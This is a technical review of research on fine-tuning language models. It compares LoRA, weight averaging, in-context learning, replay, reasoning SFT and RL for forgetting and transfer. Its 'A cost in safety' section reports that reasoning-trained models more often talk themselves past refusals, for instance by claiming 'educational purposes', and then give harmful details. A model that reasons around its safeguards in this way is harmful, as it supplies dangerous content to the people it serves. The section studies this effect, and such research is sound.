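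Researchers trace LoRA's forgetting to what they call intruder dimensions. Any matrix can be broken down into directions, ranked by how strongly the matrix amplifies them. After LoRA, some of the strongest directions are unlike any in the original matrix, which almost never happens with full fine-tuning. These are the intruders. In one Llama-2 model trained on mathematics, the researchers shrank the strongest intruder in each matrix to 30% of its size, which removed a third of the forgetting and lowered accuracy on the new task by 0.1%. Shrinking original directions of similar strength made forgetting worse, so the intruders seem to be a cause of forgetting and not just a symptom.

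Liu, Wang and Zhang (2026), in *Optimizer-Model Consistency*, argue that the 2024 result came from testing each method at only one learning rate, the one that was best for the new task. They reproduced the result that way, then trained GPT-2 and Llama-2 7B at many learning rates and plotted learning against forgetting for the saved checkpoints. When full fine-tuning used the same optimizer (the rule that turns gradients into weight changes) as pretraining, every LoRA checkpoint of GPT-2 had a full fine-tuning counterpart that had forgotten less and learned at least as much. The Llama-2 results were similar.

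Their analysis also explains why the learning rate matters so much. If pretraining has brought the model close to a minimum of its loss, a small weight change Δθ raises that loss by about

½ · Δθᵀ H Δθ

where H describes how sharply the loss curves. Forgetting therefore grows with the square of the change, and halving the change cuts forgetting to a quarter. A developer who picks the learning rate only by results on the new task will still tend to see LoRA forget less. To get the better trade-off from full fine-tuning, the developer has to measure forgetting as well.

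Other results point both ways:

- *Teaching LLMs Brazilian Healthcare* (2026) fine-tuned Qwen2.5 on clinical guidelines. With the larger of two training sets, the average over five unrelated benchmarks fell by 6.0 points with LoRA and 4.7 with full fine-tuning, and LoRA also learned less about the guidelines.
- *Low-Rank Adaptation Reduces Catastrophic Forgetting in Sequential Transformer Encoder Fine-Tuning* (2026) trained BERT on several tasks in turn. Accuracy on earlier tasks fell by 19.9 points with full fine-tuning and 0.6 with LoRA. But LoRA's final average was lower, at 59.5% against 64.5%, so it must have learned less to begin with.
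- Shuttleworth and colleagues found the opposite when they trained RoBERTa on six tasks in turn. They merged each LoRA update into the weights before starting the next, so the intruder dimensions accumulated.
- *Are Parameter-Efficient Fine-tuning Methods Really Different?* (2026) compared LoRA with five other methods that train few weights. LoRA forgot least in 9 of 12 settings, but in one of the exceptions, where it used an unusually high learning rate, it forgot most.

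The learning rate can explain part of this disagreement. The review *A Unified Study of LoRA Variants* (2026) reports that LoRA is more sensitive to it than full fine-tuning. The number of tasks and how earlier LoRA updates are handled probably explain some of the rest.

Almost all of these results concern forgetting. There is little evidence on whether LoRA helps a new skill transfer to other datasets for the same task, and it suggests little difference. In Mosbach and colleagues' experiment, models fine-tuned on RTE did about equally well on HANS with LoRA and with full fine-tuning. In the study of over 350 question-answering models, methods that train few weights showed no consistent advantage. Bobe, Vetaw and colleagues (*Diagnosing Generalization Failures in Fine-Tuned LLMs*, 2026) note that the effect of LoRA's rank on OOD robustness is still poorly understood. A developer can reasonably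 choose LoRA to save memory, but the evidence doesn't support choosing it for better transfer.

### Averaging the old and new weights

Another way to limit the change is to fine-tune normally and then move part of the way back. If θ₀ holds the original weights and θ₁ the fine-tuned ones, the averaged model uses

θ = (1 − λ) · θ₀ + λ · θ₁

with λ between 0 and 1. This costs almost nothing, and the developer can try many values of λ without further training. Wortsman, Ilharco and colleagues proposed it for image models in *Robust fine-tuning of zero-shot models* (2022).

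The quadratic formula for forgetting suggests why it could work. With λ = ½ the change is half as large, so forgetting falls to a quarter. If the loss on the new task is also quadratic and reaches its minimum at θ₁, the averaged model keeps

1 − (1 − ½)² = ¾

of the improvement. Three quarters of the gain for a quarter of the damage is a good bargain, but the calculation holds only while the weights have changed little. After a large change, nothing guarantees that a model halfway between two good ones is itself any good.

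Results for language models are mixed. *L20-Edu-135M* (2026) tried four values of λ on a very small model. With the best value, the model scored 41.50% over six tasks, compared with 41.41% for the base model and 41.37% for the fine-tuned one. The scores went up and down as λ increased, and the paper used the same six tasks to choose λ, so the gain could easily be noise. The paper calls the difference too small to establish a general benefit.

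Averaging once at the end can also fail. *ORBIT* (2026) trained language models to retrieve items by generating their identifiers, which badly damaged their ability to handle ordinary text. Only methods that averaged the weights repeatedly during training kept useful levels of both abilities. This fits the quadratic picture, since repeated averaging keeps the weights from ever moving far. *Forget About It* (2025) also averaged weights during training as models moved from mathematics to law or programming. This reduced forgetting with little compute, though in some cases no more than mixing old training data back in did.

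The main alternative to changing fewer weights is replay, which mixes old data into the fine-tuning data. *Forgetting in Language Models* (2026) found that replaying pretraining data greatly reduces forgetting. In the Brazilian study, replay helped only a little, and the model learned less about the guidelines.

Averaging can therefore help a language model keep old abilities, at least when the developer does it repeatedly. These experiments don't establish that averaging helps a new skill transfer to unfamiliar datasets, which was a major reason to use it with image models.

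### Fine-tuning against in-context learning

In-context learning changes no weights, so it can't distort what the model has already learned. Early studies found that it generalized better than fine-tuning, but they usually compared a large prompted model with a much smaller fine-tuned one. One gave a few examples to GPT-3, which has 175 billion weights, and compared it with a RoBERTa model about 500 times smaller, fine-tuned on a full training set.

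In 2023, Mosbach and colleagues removed these differences by using the same OPT models and number of examples for both methods. They repeated each comparison with ten samples of 16 examples and chose the fine-tuned checkpoints by in-distribution accuracy. The table gives the fine-tuned model's average accuracy on HANS minus the prompted model's, in points, after learning from RTE.

| | Fine-tuned 125M | Fine-tuned 6.7B | Fine-tuned 13B | Fine-tuned 30B |
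|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prompted 6.7B | 0 | +12 | +14 | +9 |
| Prompted 13B | −4 | +9 | +11 | +5 |
| Prompted 30B | −11 | +2 | +3 | −2 |

When the smallest fine-tuned model was compared with the largest prompted one, in-context learning led by 11 points, which matches the older finding. When the models were the same size, fine-tuning did much better than in-context learning at 6.7 and 13 billion weights and about equally well at 30 billion. The paper's conclusion that fine-tuning also wins at 30 billion seems to depend on choosing checkpoints by their OOD scores, which inflates fine-tuning's results.

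The choice of measure caused some of the earlier disagreement too. Awadalla and colleagues found that in-context learning had an advantage in effective robustness, not in raw OOD scores.

These results come from old models with context windows of only 2,048 tokens, too short to fit even 32 RTE examples. Most models of either kind also learned very little from the paraphrase data, so the comparison depends mainly on the NLI results.

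### Invented facts, reversals and syllogisms

In *On the generalization of language models from in-context learning and finetuning*, Lampinen, Chaudhry and colleagues (2025) tested whether a model could use new facts in ways the training text didn't spell out. They invented the facts so that the model couldn't know them from pretraining. For each dataset, they compared fine-tuning Gemini 1.5 Flash on the data with putting the data in the same model's prompt. For the largest datasets, the prompt included only an eighth of the data.

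There were four main tests.

- **Fictional celebrities.** The training text names a person and then describes them, for example as the director of a certain film. The test gives the description and asks for the name.
- **Simple reversals.** The model learns 100 comparisons such as "femp are more dangerous than glon", and has to choose whether glon are less or more dangerous than femp.
- **Syllogisms.** From "All glon are yomp" and "All troff are glon", the model has to work out how troff and yomp are related. There are 69 of these, each with six possible answers.
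- **A hierarchy of categories.** About 2,200 short articles describe 110 kinds of animals and objects, based on real ones but with nonsense names. The tests cover rephrased facts, reversals, syllogisms, and categories about which the articles give only one fact.

On the celebrities, the fine-tuned model scored close to zero and the prompted one was almost perfect. Each question offered four names, so guessing would have scored 25%. The fine-tuned model did worse because it always chose names it had been trained to produce, whatever the description. Its near-zero score therefore reflects which wrong answers the test offered as well as a failure to reverse the facts.

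In-context learning also beat fine-tuning on the syllogisms and, by a smaller margin, on the simple reversals. In the hierarchy, its lead was moderate overall and almost zero for the categories with only one fact. Fine-tuning did better than chance on the hierarchy's reversals, perhaps because related facts in other articles implied the same answer.

Lampinen and colleagues then used in-context learning to improve the fine-tuning data. They had a language model rephrase and reverse each training sentence. They also gave it the whole dataset along with one document, and asked it to write out what followed from combining them. Fine-tuning on the original text plus these inferences did much better than using the original text alone. It nearly matched in-context learning on the celebrity data and often beat it elsewhere.

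That result is useful for anyone who wants a model to learn new documents, but it is less informative about how fine-tuning generalizes. The model had done the generalizing in context, before the fine-tuning began. The instructions for the first step included worked examples of reversals, so the added text probably contained many of the reversed facts in the test. These would count as semantic duplicates of test items, in the terms used for contamination.

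The advantage of in-context learning shrank when the researchers replaced the celebrities' names with nonsense words. The smaller Gemini 1.5 Flash-8B did worse in context than after fine-tuning on some tests, including the syllogisms. When the task was to learn an invented procedure for transforming formulas, in-context learning was generally better with few examples, but only fine-tuning improved as the number of examples grew.

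The two studies disagree mostly because they taught different things. Mosbach and colleagues' examples showed the model which task to do, and a large model could probably already judge whether one sentence follows from another. Fine-tuning and prompting can both bring out an existing skill. Lampinen and colleagues' text contained facts that the model had to combine. With the text in the prompt, the model can read both premises while it works out the answer, but after fine-tuning it has to recall them from its weights. Often the cue it is given is a part of the fact that never came first in training.

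## Which training examples, and how much training, help a model transfer?

The experiments with invented facts showed that the choice of training examples can matter a great deal even when the model and the training method stay the same. Other researchers have varied the wording of the prompts, the kind of answer, the number of examples and the length of training. Some of their studies measure target performance, which is the score on new items of the kind the model trained on, while others measure transfer to different data or retention of old abilities.

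### Choosing a dataset

Harada, Yamauchi and colleagues (2025), in *Massive Supervised Fine-tuning Experiments*, fine-tuned twelve base models of 7 to 9 billion weights on ten English datasets, using 1,000 examples from each. The datasets cover general instructions, programming, mathematics and older language tasks such as reading comprehension. The main results cover ten of the models on twelve benchmarks. Some benchmarks are close to the training data and others are not, so the results mix target performance with transfer.

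Alpaca and UltraChat, two sets of general instructions, raised scores fairly consistently. The two mathematics sets mostly helped on mathematics, while Magicoder, a programming set, helped on a wider range of tests. The sets drawn from FLAN, a collection of older language tasks, lowered most scores, except on Natural Questions, a benchmark whose training questions are part of FLAN. LIMA, a set of carefully chosen examples, did less well than Alpaca and UltraChat.

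These effects depended partly on the model. Harada and colleagues tabulated each model's score changes by dataset and benchmark. About five patterns accounted for over 90% of the variation across all the tables, so the models responded in broadly similar ways, especially within a model family. But two datasets that had similar effects on one model could have unrelated or opposite effects on another. Some models improved with almost every dataset, while others barely improved at all. A developer who changes the base model therefore can't assume that the same dataset will still work well.

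The best predictor of a dataset's benefit was its perplexity for the base model:

perplexity = exp(−(1/T) · Σ log p(x_t | earlier tokens))

Perplexity is low when the model already assigns the text a high probability. If it gives each token a probability of 1/4, for example, the perplexity is 4. For many models and benchmarks, datasets with lower perplexity brought larger gains. Average example length and topic similarity were weaker predictors of those gains.

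Harada and colleagues suggest that a model has little to learn or unlearn from low-perplexity data. But they compared existing datasets, which also differ in subject, style and answer length, and ten datasets are too few to separate these influences. Low perplexity could even mean that the model had seen a dataset in pretraining, since many tests of whether a text was in the training data rely on perplexity.

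Training on 20,000 examples had no consistent advantage over training on 1,000 for the three models tested. These datasets may mainly teach a base model how to respond to an instruction, which perhaps doesn't take many examples.

### Varied prompts and worked answers

A dataset can also teach a model to ignore part of its prompt. *Debunk the Myth of SFT Generalization* (Lin, Sang and colleagues, 2025) studied this by fine-tuning Qwen2.5 7B and Llama 3.1 8B on answers to two puzzles, without any reasoning. In Sokoban, the model moves around a grid and pushes boxes onto marked squares, and the prompts always called the moves up, down, left and right. In General Points, the model combines four playing cards into a formula that equals 24, and the prompts always gave the jack, queen and king a value of 10.

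They then changed the instructions so that the prompt asked for 1 instead of up, 2 instead of down and so on. Success in Sokoban fell from 98% to 0% for Qwen and from 92% to 0% for Llama. To find out why, they built a fake version of the test, in which the prompt asked for numbers but the scoring accepted only the old words. Qwen scored 93% on it and Llama 90%. Both models could still solve the puzzles, but they answered with the old names for the moves. Early in training they had mostly followed the new instructions, but they lost this ability as training went on.

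A likely reason is that when the instruction never changes, the model can get every training answer right from the puzzle alone, so training doesn't reward it for using the instruction. This explanation also fits Llama's 68% score in General Points when the fake test kept the old card values. Qwen scored only 1% on that test, so its failures with the cards must have another cause.

Lin and colleagues tried two changes to the training data. They varied the prompts, using four random words for the moves in each Sokoban example and different values for the face cards, and always stating the meaning. They also replaced the bare answers with answers that included a chain of thought (CoT). These are Qwen's success rates in percent:

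| Training data | Sokoban, as in training | Sokoban, symbols for moves | Sokoban, larger grid and two boxes | Cards, as in training | Cards, J, Q and K worth 5 | Cards, some numbers from 14 to 19 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed prompts, answers only | 98 | 0 | 19 | 61 | 23 | 2 |
| Varied prompts, answers only | 91 | 84 | 9 | 78 | 71 | 3 |
| Fixed prompts, CoT | 100 | 22 | 28 | 95 | 90 | 80 |
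| Varied prompts, CoT | 100 | 100 | 40 | 96 | 93 | 84 |

Training on varied prompts fixed most of the failures on changed instructions but didn't help with harder puzzles. It also hardly helped when the face cards were worth 12, because the training puzzles had no numbers above 10. Qwen scored 9% with face cards worth 12.

CoT answers helped with most of the harder puzzles, and on the card task they also fixed the failures on changed instructions. But Qwen's score fell from 64% to 53% on a larger Sokoban grid with a single box, and rose from 0 to only 26% with five cards instead of four.

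The comparison between fixed and varied prompts is fairly clean, since little else differs between the two datasets. However, varied prompts also bring the test with symbols closer to the training data, because the model has practised reading new names for the moves. That is a good reason to use them, but it makes the test less demanding.

The effect of CoT is harder to isolate. Lin and colleagues first trained another model, Qwen3 8B, on each puzzle with RL, then had it write the reasoning and kept only the correct answers. The original Sokoban answers came from a search program. Any benefit from the CoT data may therefore come partly from skill that Qwen3 gained through RL, and not only from the written reasoning. They also chose each method's best checkpoint by its average score, which included the changed and harder puzzles, so the reported scores are probably somewhat too high.

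Penalizing the model during training for moving away from the base model was less effective against changed instructions than varying the prompts, and it could lower scores on the harder puzzles.

### Why a short run can look like a failure

Ren, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Generalization in Reasoning SFT*, tested whether training on long reasoning about mathematics improves other abilities. Their main dataset has 20,480 problems with answers generated by Qwen3 32B, each including a long chain of thought. They kept only answers with the right result. They trained base models for eight passes through the data (640 steps of 256 examples each) and tested them during training.

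The table gives average scores in percent for three runs of Qwen3 14B. MATH500 is a set of 500 mathematics problems, and GPQA-Diamond is a subset of 198 GPQA science questions. The last column gives the average length of the model's answers to GPQA-Diamond questions.

| Steps | Passes | MATH500 | LiveCodeBench | GPQA-Diamond | IFEval | Tokens per answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 77.8 | 37.5 | 41.8 | 64.2 | 1,000 |
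| 20 | ¼ | 68.2 | 15.5 | 29.3 | 35.6 | 23,300 |
| 40 | ½ | 88.1 | 38.6 | 40.3 | 45.4 | 19,200 |
| 80 | 1 | 90.6 | 42.0 | 46.1 | 58.2 | 17,000 |
| 160 | 2 | 93.4 | 48.2 | 51.7 | 61.7 | 14,100 |
| 320 | 4 | 94.9 | 53.3 | 60.0 | 65.9 | 10,000 |
| 640 | 8 | 95.3 | 54.5 | 63.4 | 68.4 | 9,000 |

All four scores fell sharply in the first 20 steps but ended above the base model's. Mathematics recovered fastest and instruction following (IFEval) slowest. A researcher who stopped after one pass would conclude that training on mathematics damages instruction following. Ren and colleagues got this result from a separate one-pass run, which ended at 54.3% on IFEval. Another one-pass run, with a learning rate one fifth as high, ended at 40.5%.

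The length of the answers helps explain the dip. After 20 training steps, the model wrote about 23 times as much per science question as the base model, and the test cut answers off at 32,768 tokens. The model had apparently learned to write at length before it learned to reach a conclusion. Some of the dip therefore probably came from unfinished answers, and the model may still have had the knowledge it needed. As training continued, its answers became shorter and more often correct.

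The pattern was similar when another model, DeepSeek-R1, wrote the answers, and when Ren and colleagues trained on programming problems instead of mathematics. It also appeared in other model families, but instruction following didn't always recover. IBM's Granite 4.1 8B rose from 31.6% to 50.2% on GPQA-Diamond but fell from 55.2% to 42.3% on IFEval. InternLM2.5 20B also ended below its starting score on IFEval.

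### Repeating examples or adding new ones

Training for longer on the same data adds steps and also repeats examples. To separate the two, Ren and colleagues compared three runs of Qwen3 14B with 640 steps each:

| Different examples | Passes | Examples per step | AIME 2024 (%) | LiveCodeBench (%) | GPQA-Diamond (%) | IFEval (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20,000 | 8 | 256 | 66.0 | 55.1 | 63.3 | 68.9 |
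| 2,500 | 8 | 32 | 61.7 | 51.7 | 59.9 | 63.4 |
| 20,000 | 1 | 32 | 48.0 | 45.4 | 46.8 | 59.8 |

The only planned difference between the two runs was that one trained on 2,500 examples eight times and the other trained on 20,000 examples once. Both took the same number of steps of the same size and processed about 20,000 examples in total. The run with repeated examples scored higher on all four tests, by 13 points on GPQA-Diamond.

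This is surprising because one would expect a model to learn more from a new example than from one it has already seen. Long reasoning may be too hard to learn from a single reading. Performance on mathematics, the target task, also improved, along with transfer.

Among the eight-pass runs, the larger dataset did better, and Ren and colleagues credit its greater diversity. But each training step on the larger dataset also covered eight times as many examples, so the model processed eight times as much text. We therefore can't tell from this comparison how much of the gain came from diversity.

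### When training goes on too long

Repetition eventually causes overfitting, in which a model fits its training examples more closely but does worse on new ones. Ren and colleagues tried to cause it by doubling the training to 16 passes, and then by making the learning rate more aggressive than the default schedule, which lowers it towards zero by the end of training.

| Passes | Learning rate | AIME 2024 (%) | LiveCodeBench (%) | GPQA-Diamond (%) | IFEval (%) |
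|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | Falling | 66.0 | 55.1 | 63.3 | 68.9 |
| 16 | Falling | 68.7 | 58.0 | 63.3 | 65.6 |
| 16 | Constant | 64.7 | 54.7 | 62.3 | 60.9 |
| 16 | Constant, twice as high | 37.0 | 30.9 | 49.7 | 49.5 |

Doubling the number of passes did little harm by itself. Keeping the learning rate constant mainly hurt instruction following. The scores collapsed only when the constant rate was also twice as high. In that run, the LiveCodeBench score reached 51.3% after four passes, then fell to 30.9%.

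Severe overfitting should be easy to notice without an OOD test, because the mathematics scores also fell and the answers grew longer again. The milder loss of instruction following would be easier to miss, because the model still scored 94.9% on MATH500 with the constant rate at its original level.

### Reasoning, quality and subject

Ren and colleagues also compared four training sets of about 20,000 examples, again for eight passes:

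- **Mathematics with CoT** is the main dataset.
- **Mathematics without CoT** has the same problems and final solutions, with the preceding reasoning removed.
- **NuminaMath** has the same problems with solutions written by people, which are usually short and sometimes skip steps.
- **Countdown** is a number game in which the model has to reach a target by combining given numbers with +, −, × and ÷. Qwen3 32B wrote the answers, with a long CoT.

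These are the scores of Qwen3 14B in percent:

| Training set | MATH500 | AIME 2024 | LiveCodeBench | GPQA-Diamond | IFEval |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 77.8 | 14.7 | 37.5 | 41.8 | 64.2 |
| Mathematics with CoT | 95.1 | 66.0 | 55.1 | 63.3 | 68.9 |
| Mathematics without CoT | 82.4 | 17.0 | 40.3 | 48.3 | 71.7 |
| NuminaMath | 74.8 | 14.0 | 20.4 | 38.4 | 52.8 |
| Countdown | 91.5 | 41.7 | 43.8 | 53.0 | 61.3 |

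The effect of CoT is easiest to see in the first two sets, because Ren and colleagues changed only the reasoning between them. Including the reasoning raised scores by 15 points on GPQA-Diamond and 49 on AIME but lowered the IFEval score by 3. Even without the reasoning, training raised the GPQA-Diamond score by several points, some of which may come from learning the answer format. The reasoning also makes each example much longer, so the model trains on more text.

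Training on NuminaMath lowered the score on every test in the table. Ren and colleagues attribute this to poor data quality, which is plausible, but the solutions also had a different author. Solutions from Qwen3 32B probably have lower perplexity for a smaller Qwen3 model than solutions written by people, and Harada and colleagues found that low perplexity is associated with larger gains. InternLM2.5, which isn't a Qwen model, also did worse with NuminaMath, so a shared model family can't fully explain the result. A fairer test of quality would compare good and bad solutions from the same author. Similarly, a comparison of SFT with RL can depend on whether the SFT answers are as good as those the model produces in RL.

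Training on Countdown, a game that requires only simple arithmetic, improved Qwen3 14B more on mathematics and science than training on real mathematics problems without CoT did. Ren and colleagues conclude that the model picks up general procedures, such as trying an approach, checking it and going back. This fits the earlier evidence that the subject of the training data can matter less than its form. But the model may have learned these procedures in pretraining, in which case training on the game only taught it to use them.

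### How strong the base model is

To vary the strength of the base model, Ren and colleagues trained four sizes of Qwen3 on the mathematics data with CoT. The table shows scores in percent before and after training.

| Model | MATH500 | LiveCodeBench | GPQA-Diamond |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 1.7B | 58.9 → 56.2 | 9.1 → 7.0 | 14.3 → 9.4 |
| Qwen3 4B | 70.8 → 86.2 | 20.6 → 24.4 | 14.6 → 37.9 |
| Qwen3 8B | 76.8 → 90.1 | 29.1 → 31.0 | 37.5 → 48.5 |
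| Qwen3 14B | 77.8 → 95.1 | 37.5 → 55.1 | 41.8 → 63.3 |

The largest model improved most on mathematics and programming, and the smallest got slightly worse on all three tests. On GPQA-Diamond, the 4B model gained even more than the 14B model, but much of its gain may come from giving usable answers more often. Before training, it scored well below the 25% expected from guessing among four options, presumably because it often failed to give a usable answer.

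The smallest model also seems to struggle to finish its answers. After training, its answers to GPQA-Diamond averaged 28,200 tokens, not far below the limit. In one example, it found the right candidates early, then repeated the same check dozens of times until it reached the limit. Training a weak model to imitate long reasoning can therefore be a mistake. When Ren and colleagues trained this model on the same problems without CoT, it scored 27.1%, compared with 9.4% with CoT.

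They interpret this as copying the surface of reasoning without its substance. As further evidence, they compared the probabilities that the 14B and 1.7B models gave to the tokens of 11 long training answers. The 14B model's advantage was greatest on words such as "alternatively" and "wait", which often mark a change of approach. The 1.7B model still learned something useful, as its score on MMLU-Pro, a harder version of MMLU, rose from 22.0% to 33.7%. All four model sizes used the same learning rate, which may have suited some better than others.

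The number of weights is only a rough guide to a model's strength. InternLM2.5 20B is larger than Qwen3 14B but scored only 53.7% on MATH500 before training on the Countdown game. That training raised its score by less than a point, while Qwen3 14B gained almost 14 points. Ren and colleagues suggest that Countdown teaches a way of working but no mathematics, so the base model must already know enough mathematics to apply it. But the two models' pretraining also differs in other ways, and a Qwen model wrote the training answers, so this comparison doesn't isolate the effect of mathematical knowledge.

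### A cost in safety

Learning to reason made the models more likely to comply with harmful requests. As judged by GPT-4.1, Qwen3 14B fully complied with 20.0% of the 300 harmful requests in HEx-PHI before training and 53.7% after training on mathematics with CoT. After training on the same problems and solutions without the reasoning, the figure was 23.3%, so the mathematics itself can't account for most of the increase.

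Before training, the models often gave brief refusals. Afterwards, a model might first note the danger, then reason that it could answer "for educational purposes", and then give harmful details. Ren and colleagues searched the reasoning for such phrases and flagged 6.3% of the base model's answers, 31.0% after training without chain-of-thought, and 67.3% after training with it. They suggest that training on long reasoning strengthens a habit of working around obstacles, including refusals.

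The phrase counts are weaker evidence than the comparison of training sets. An answer was flagged if its reasoning contained more than two of the phrases, and longer reasoning has more chances to include them. During training on CoT, the share of flagged answers rose and fell closely with the share of harmful ones, but that doesn't show that the excuses cause the harmful answers.

### Mixing in pretraining data

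Developers usually use replay, which means mixing old data into fine-tuning, to prevent forgetting. Kotha and Liang (2026) found that replay can also improve performance on the target task (*Replaying pre-training data improves fine-tuning*).

Kotha and Liang trained models with 150 million weights from scratch on 4 billion tokens, nearly all of them general web text. The target data were 4 million tokens of mathematics, code or instructions. In ordinary fine-tuning, the model trains on all the web text first and the target data last. For replay, they moved some of the web text into the last stage and shortened the first stage to match. The total amount of training stayed the same, so the two methods differ mainly in the order of the data.

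They scored each method by its loss on held-out target data, then converted the loss into data efficiency. Let N(L) be the amount of target data that a fixed reference method needs to reach a loss L. If ordinary fine-tuning reaches L_1 and replay reaches L_2, then

gain in data efficiency = N(L_2) / N(L_1)

With the best share of replayed web text, fine-tuning was 1.87 times as data-efficient for instructions, 1.49 times for mathematics and 1.09 times for code. Ordinary fine-tuning on instructions would therefore have needed about 7.5 million tokens instead of 4 million to do as well. The web text may help by keeping the model from overfitting to such a small dataset.

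Kotha and Liang also tested replay on larger models. They fine-tuned the chat version of Llama 3.1 8B on demonstrations of web navigation, and mixing in general instructions improved its accuracy by up to 4.5%. They trained the base version on 200 million tokens of Basque, and mixing in general text improved its accuracy on Basque questions by 2%.

These experiments added replay to the full target data, so the runs were longer. If a share ρ of the steps is replay, a run has 1/(1 − ρ) times as many steps, or a third more when ρ is one quarter. The longer runs may explain part of these gains.

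The experiments with small models measure only target performance. The Basque test comes closest to measuring transfer, because the model trained on ordinary text and then had to answer questions. None of the experiments tests a skill on several unfamiliar datasets, so they don't show that replay helps a model generalize across such datasets.

### Adding target data during pretraining

A developer who controls pretraining can also include some of the target data there. Kotha and Liang tried this with their small models, using one continuous learning-rate schedule for all of training. That schedule alone made the target data 2.8 to 9.9 times as effective as in ordinary fine-tuning, a larger gain than replay brought. The table shows the further gains in data efficiency from replay and from early target data:

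| Target data | Replay alone | Best mix of replay and early target data |
|---|---|---|
| Instructions | 2.06 | 4.80 |
| Mathematics | 1.85 | 2.49 |
| Code | 1.53 | 1.53 |

Using target data early more than doubled the gain for instructions but added nothing for code. Early target data and replay also partly substitute for each other, as replay no longer helped when three quarters of the code was already in the first stage.

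Spreading the target data through pretraining also allows more repetition, because the general text in every batch limits overfitting. A model that trains on the target data alone can overfit after a few passes. If a dataset of 300 million tokens makes up 5% of a pretraining run of 200 billion tokens, the model passes over it about 33 times. At the same share, a dataset of 3 million tokens would be repeated over 3,000 times, which is too many for the general text to offset, so the developer would need to use a much smaller share or add the data later in pretraining.

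Early exposure should also help retention, because a model that has already learned much of the target domain needs smaller weight changes in fine-tuning. Most developers fine-tune a model that someone else pretrained, so they can use replay but can't add their data earlier.

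## Does reinforcement learning transfer better than supervised fine-tuning?

Most of the fine-tuning described so far was SFT. A 2026 study found that much of RL's lead over SFT on unfamiliar data disappears when the two methods train on more similar data. Many researchers had come to believe in 2025 that skills learned through RL transfer better, but the comparisons behind that belief gave the two methods very different data.

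### The two objectives

Let π(y | x) be the probability that the model gives the answer y to the prompt x. SFT minimizes

L_SFT = −E[log π(y* | x)]

where y* is the reference answer and E is the average over the dataset. RL maximizes the average reward

J_RL = E[r(x, y)], with y sampled from π(· | x)

where r is usually 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one. In practice, each training step moves the weights in the direction

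E[A(x, y) · ∇ log π(y | x)]

Here ∇ log π(y | x) is the change in weights that makes y more likely, and A is the advantage, which says how much better y was than the model's other answers. GRPO, a common RL method, samples a group of answers to each prompt and sets

A_i = (r_i − mean reward of the group) / (standard deviation of the group's rewards)

Suppose the model gets two of eight attempts right. The mean is 0.25 and the standard deviation 0.43, so each right answer has an advantage of +1.73 and each wrong one −0.58. If all eight attempts are right or all are wrong, every advantage is zero and the model learns nothing from that prompt.

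The RL update would be the same as the SFT update if the advantage were 1 and a fixed reference answer replaced the sampled one. RL therefore differs from SFT in that it trains on the model's own answers and also makes wrong answers less likely. The two methods may also differ in how far they move the model, because RL can only reinforce answers the model already gives occasionally, while SFT makes the reference answer more likely however improbable it was.

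### New rules for a card game and a street map

In *SFT Memorizes, RL Generalizes*, Chu, Zhai and colleagues (2025) tested both methods on two tasks whose rules they could change. They used Llama 3.2 Vision 11B, which handles text and images. One task was General Points, a card game that Lin and colleagues also used. The jack, queen and king all counted as 10 in training, but as 11, 12 and 13 in the test. In the other task, the model followed directions through real streets. It trained with compass directions such as "north" and had to use "left", "slightly right" and so on in the test. The prompt always stated the current rule.

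After a first round of SFT, they continued training one copy of the model with RL and another with SFT, using equal compute. The table shows the percentage of hands solved or steps taken correctly under the new rules.

| Task | After the first SFT | After RL | After more SFT |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cards, as text | 11.5 | 15.0 | 3.4 |
| Cards, as images | 11.2 | 14.2 | 5.6 |
| Navigation, as text | 80.8 | 91.8 | 1.3 |
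| Navigation, as images | 35.7 | 45.0 | 2.5 |

The model could probably still navigate when its score fell from 80.8% to 1.3%. A model that outputs "north" when the prompt requires "left" scores close to zero however well it can navigate. Lin and colleagues found this kind of failure in a box-pushing puzzle, and SFT on varied prompts largely fixed it. Chu and colleagues also tried more varied SFT data for the card game, but they added failed attempts with feedback, not new rules. Still, RL training also used a single rule, and it didn't cause the same drop.

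With equal compute, SFT trained on about three times as many tokens as RL, according to the paper's formulas, because much of RL's compute goes to generating answers. This gave SFT more opportunity to overfit.

RL also trained the model to use feedback. A program checked each formula and let the model try again, up to five times, and the test allowed the same retries. When Chu and colleagues allowed only one attempt, RL raised the score under the new card rule by 0.5 points, compared with 6.0 points with ten attempts. The main SFT runs trained on single, correct answers, with no examples of correcting mistakes.

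RL also did better when the images changed but the rules stayed the same. Training on black cards with RL raised the success rate on red cards from 23.6% to 41.2%, while SFT lowered it to 13.7%. Training on routes in New York with RL raised the success rate on routes around the world from 16.7% to 77.8%, while SFT lowered it to 11.1%. That test has only 18 routes, so the model completed eleven more after RL and one fewer after SFT.

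RL needed the first round of SFT. Without it, the model's answers to the card game were so rambling that the program couldn't extract a formula to reward, and every RL run failed. RL also couldn't fix a model that had already overfitted to the training rule. The experiment therefore compares SFT followed by RL with SFT alone.

### From mathematics to other tasks

Huan, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Does Math Reasoning Improve General LLM Capabilities?*, trained on mathematics and tested on other subjects. They divided their benchmarks into mathematics, other reasoning (such as science, programming and planning) and non-reasoning tasks (such as conversation and following instructions). For a group g of benchmarks, the average relative gain is

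ΔR_g = average over the group of (score after training − base score) / base score

The transferability index is the gain in another group as a percentage of the gain in mathematics:

TI_other = 100 · ΔR_other / ΔR_math

TI_non = 100 · ΔR_non / ΔR_math

In their controlled experiment, they trained Qwen3 14B on 47,000 mathematics problems. For SFT, the larger Qwen3 32B wrote the answers, and they kept only correct ones. For RL, they used GRPO and rewarded correct results. These are the average scores in percent, calculated from the individual benchmarks:

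| Training | Mathematics | Other reasoning | Non-reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 27.7 | 30.2 | 45.7 |
| SFT | 49.8 | 45.3 | 21.1 |
| RL | 53.8 | 51.0 | 53.2 |

The paper reports a TI_other of 68.6 for SFT and 79.6 for RL, but calculating it from the paper's benchmark scores gives about 86 and 84, which makes the two methods practically equal on this index. Most of both figures comes from ACPBench, a planning test on which the base model scored 10.7% and the trained models over 65%. The base model probably often failed to give a usable answer, since 10.7% is very low for multiple-choice questions.

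Learning little mathematics can also inflate a model's index, because ΔR_math is in the denominator. A second SFT model, trained on answers without long reasoning, reached only 32.3% in mathematics but had a TI_other of 741.5, so the plain scores are more informative than the index.

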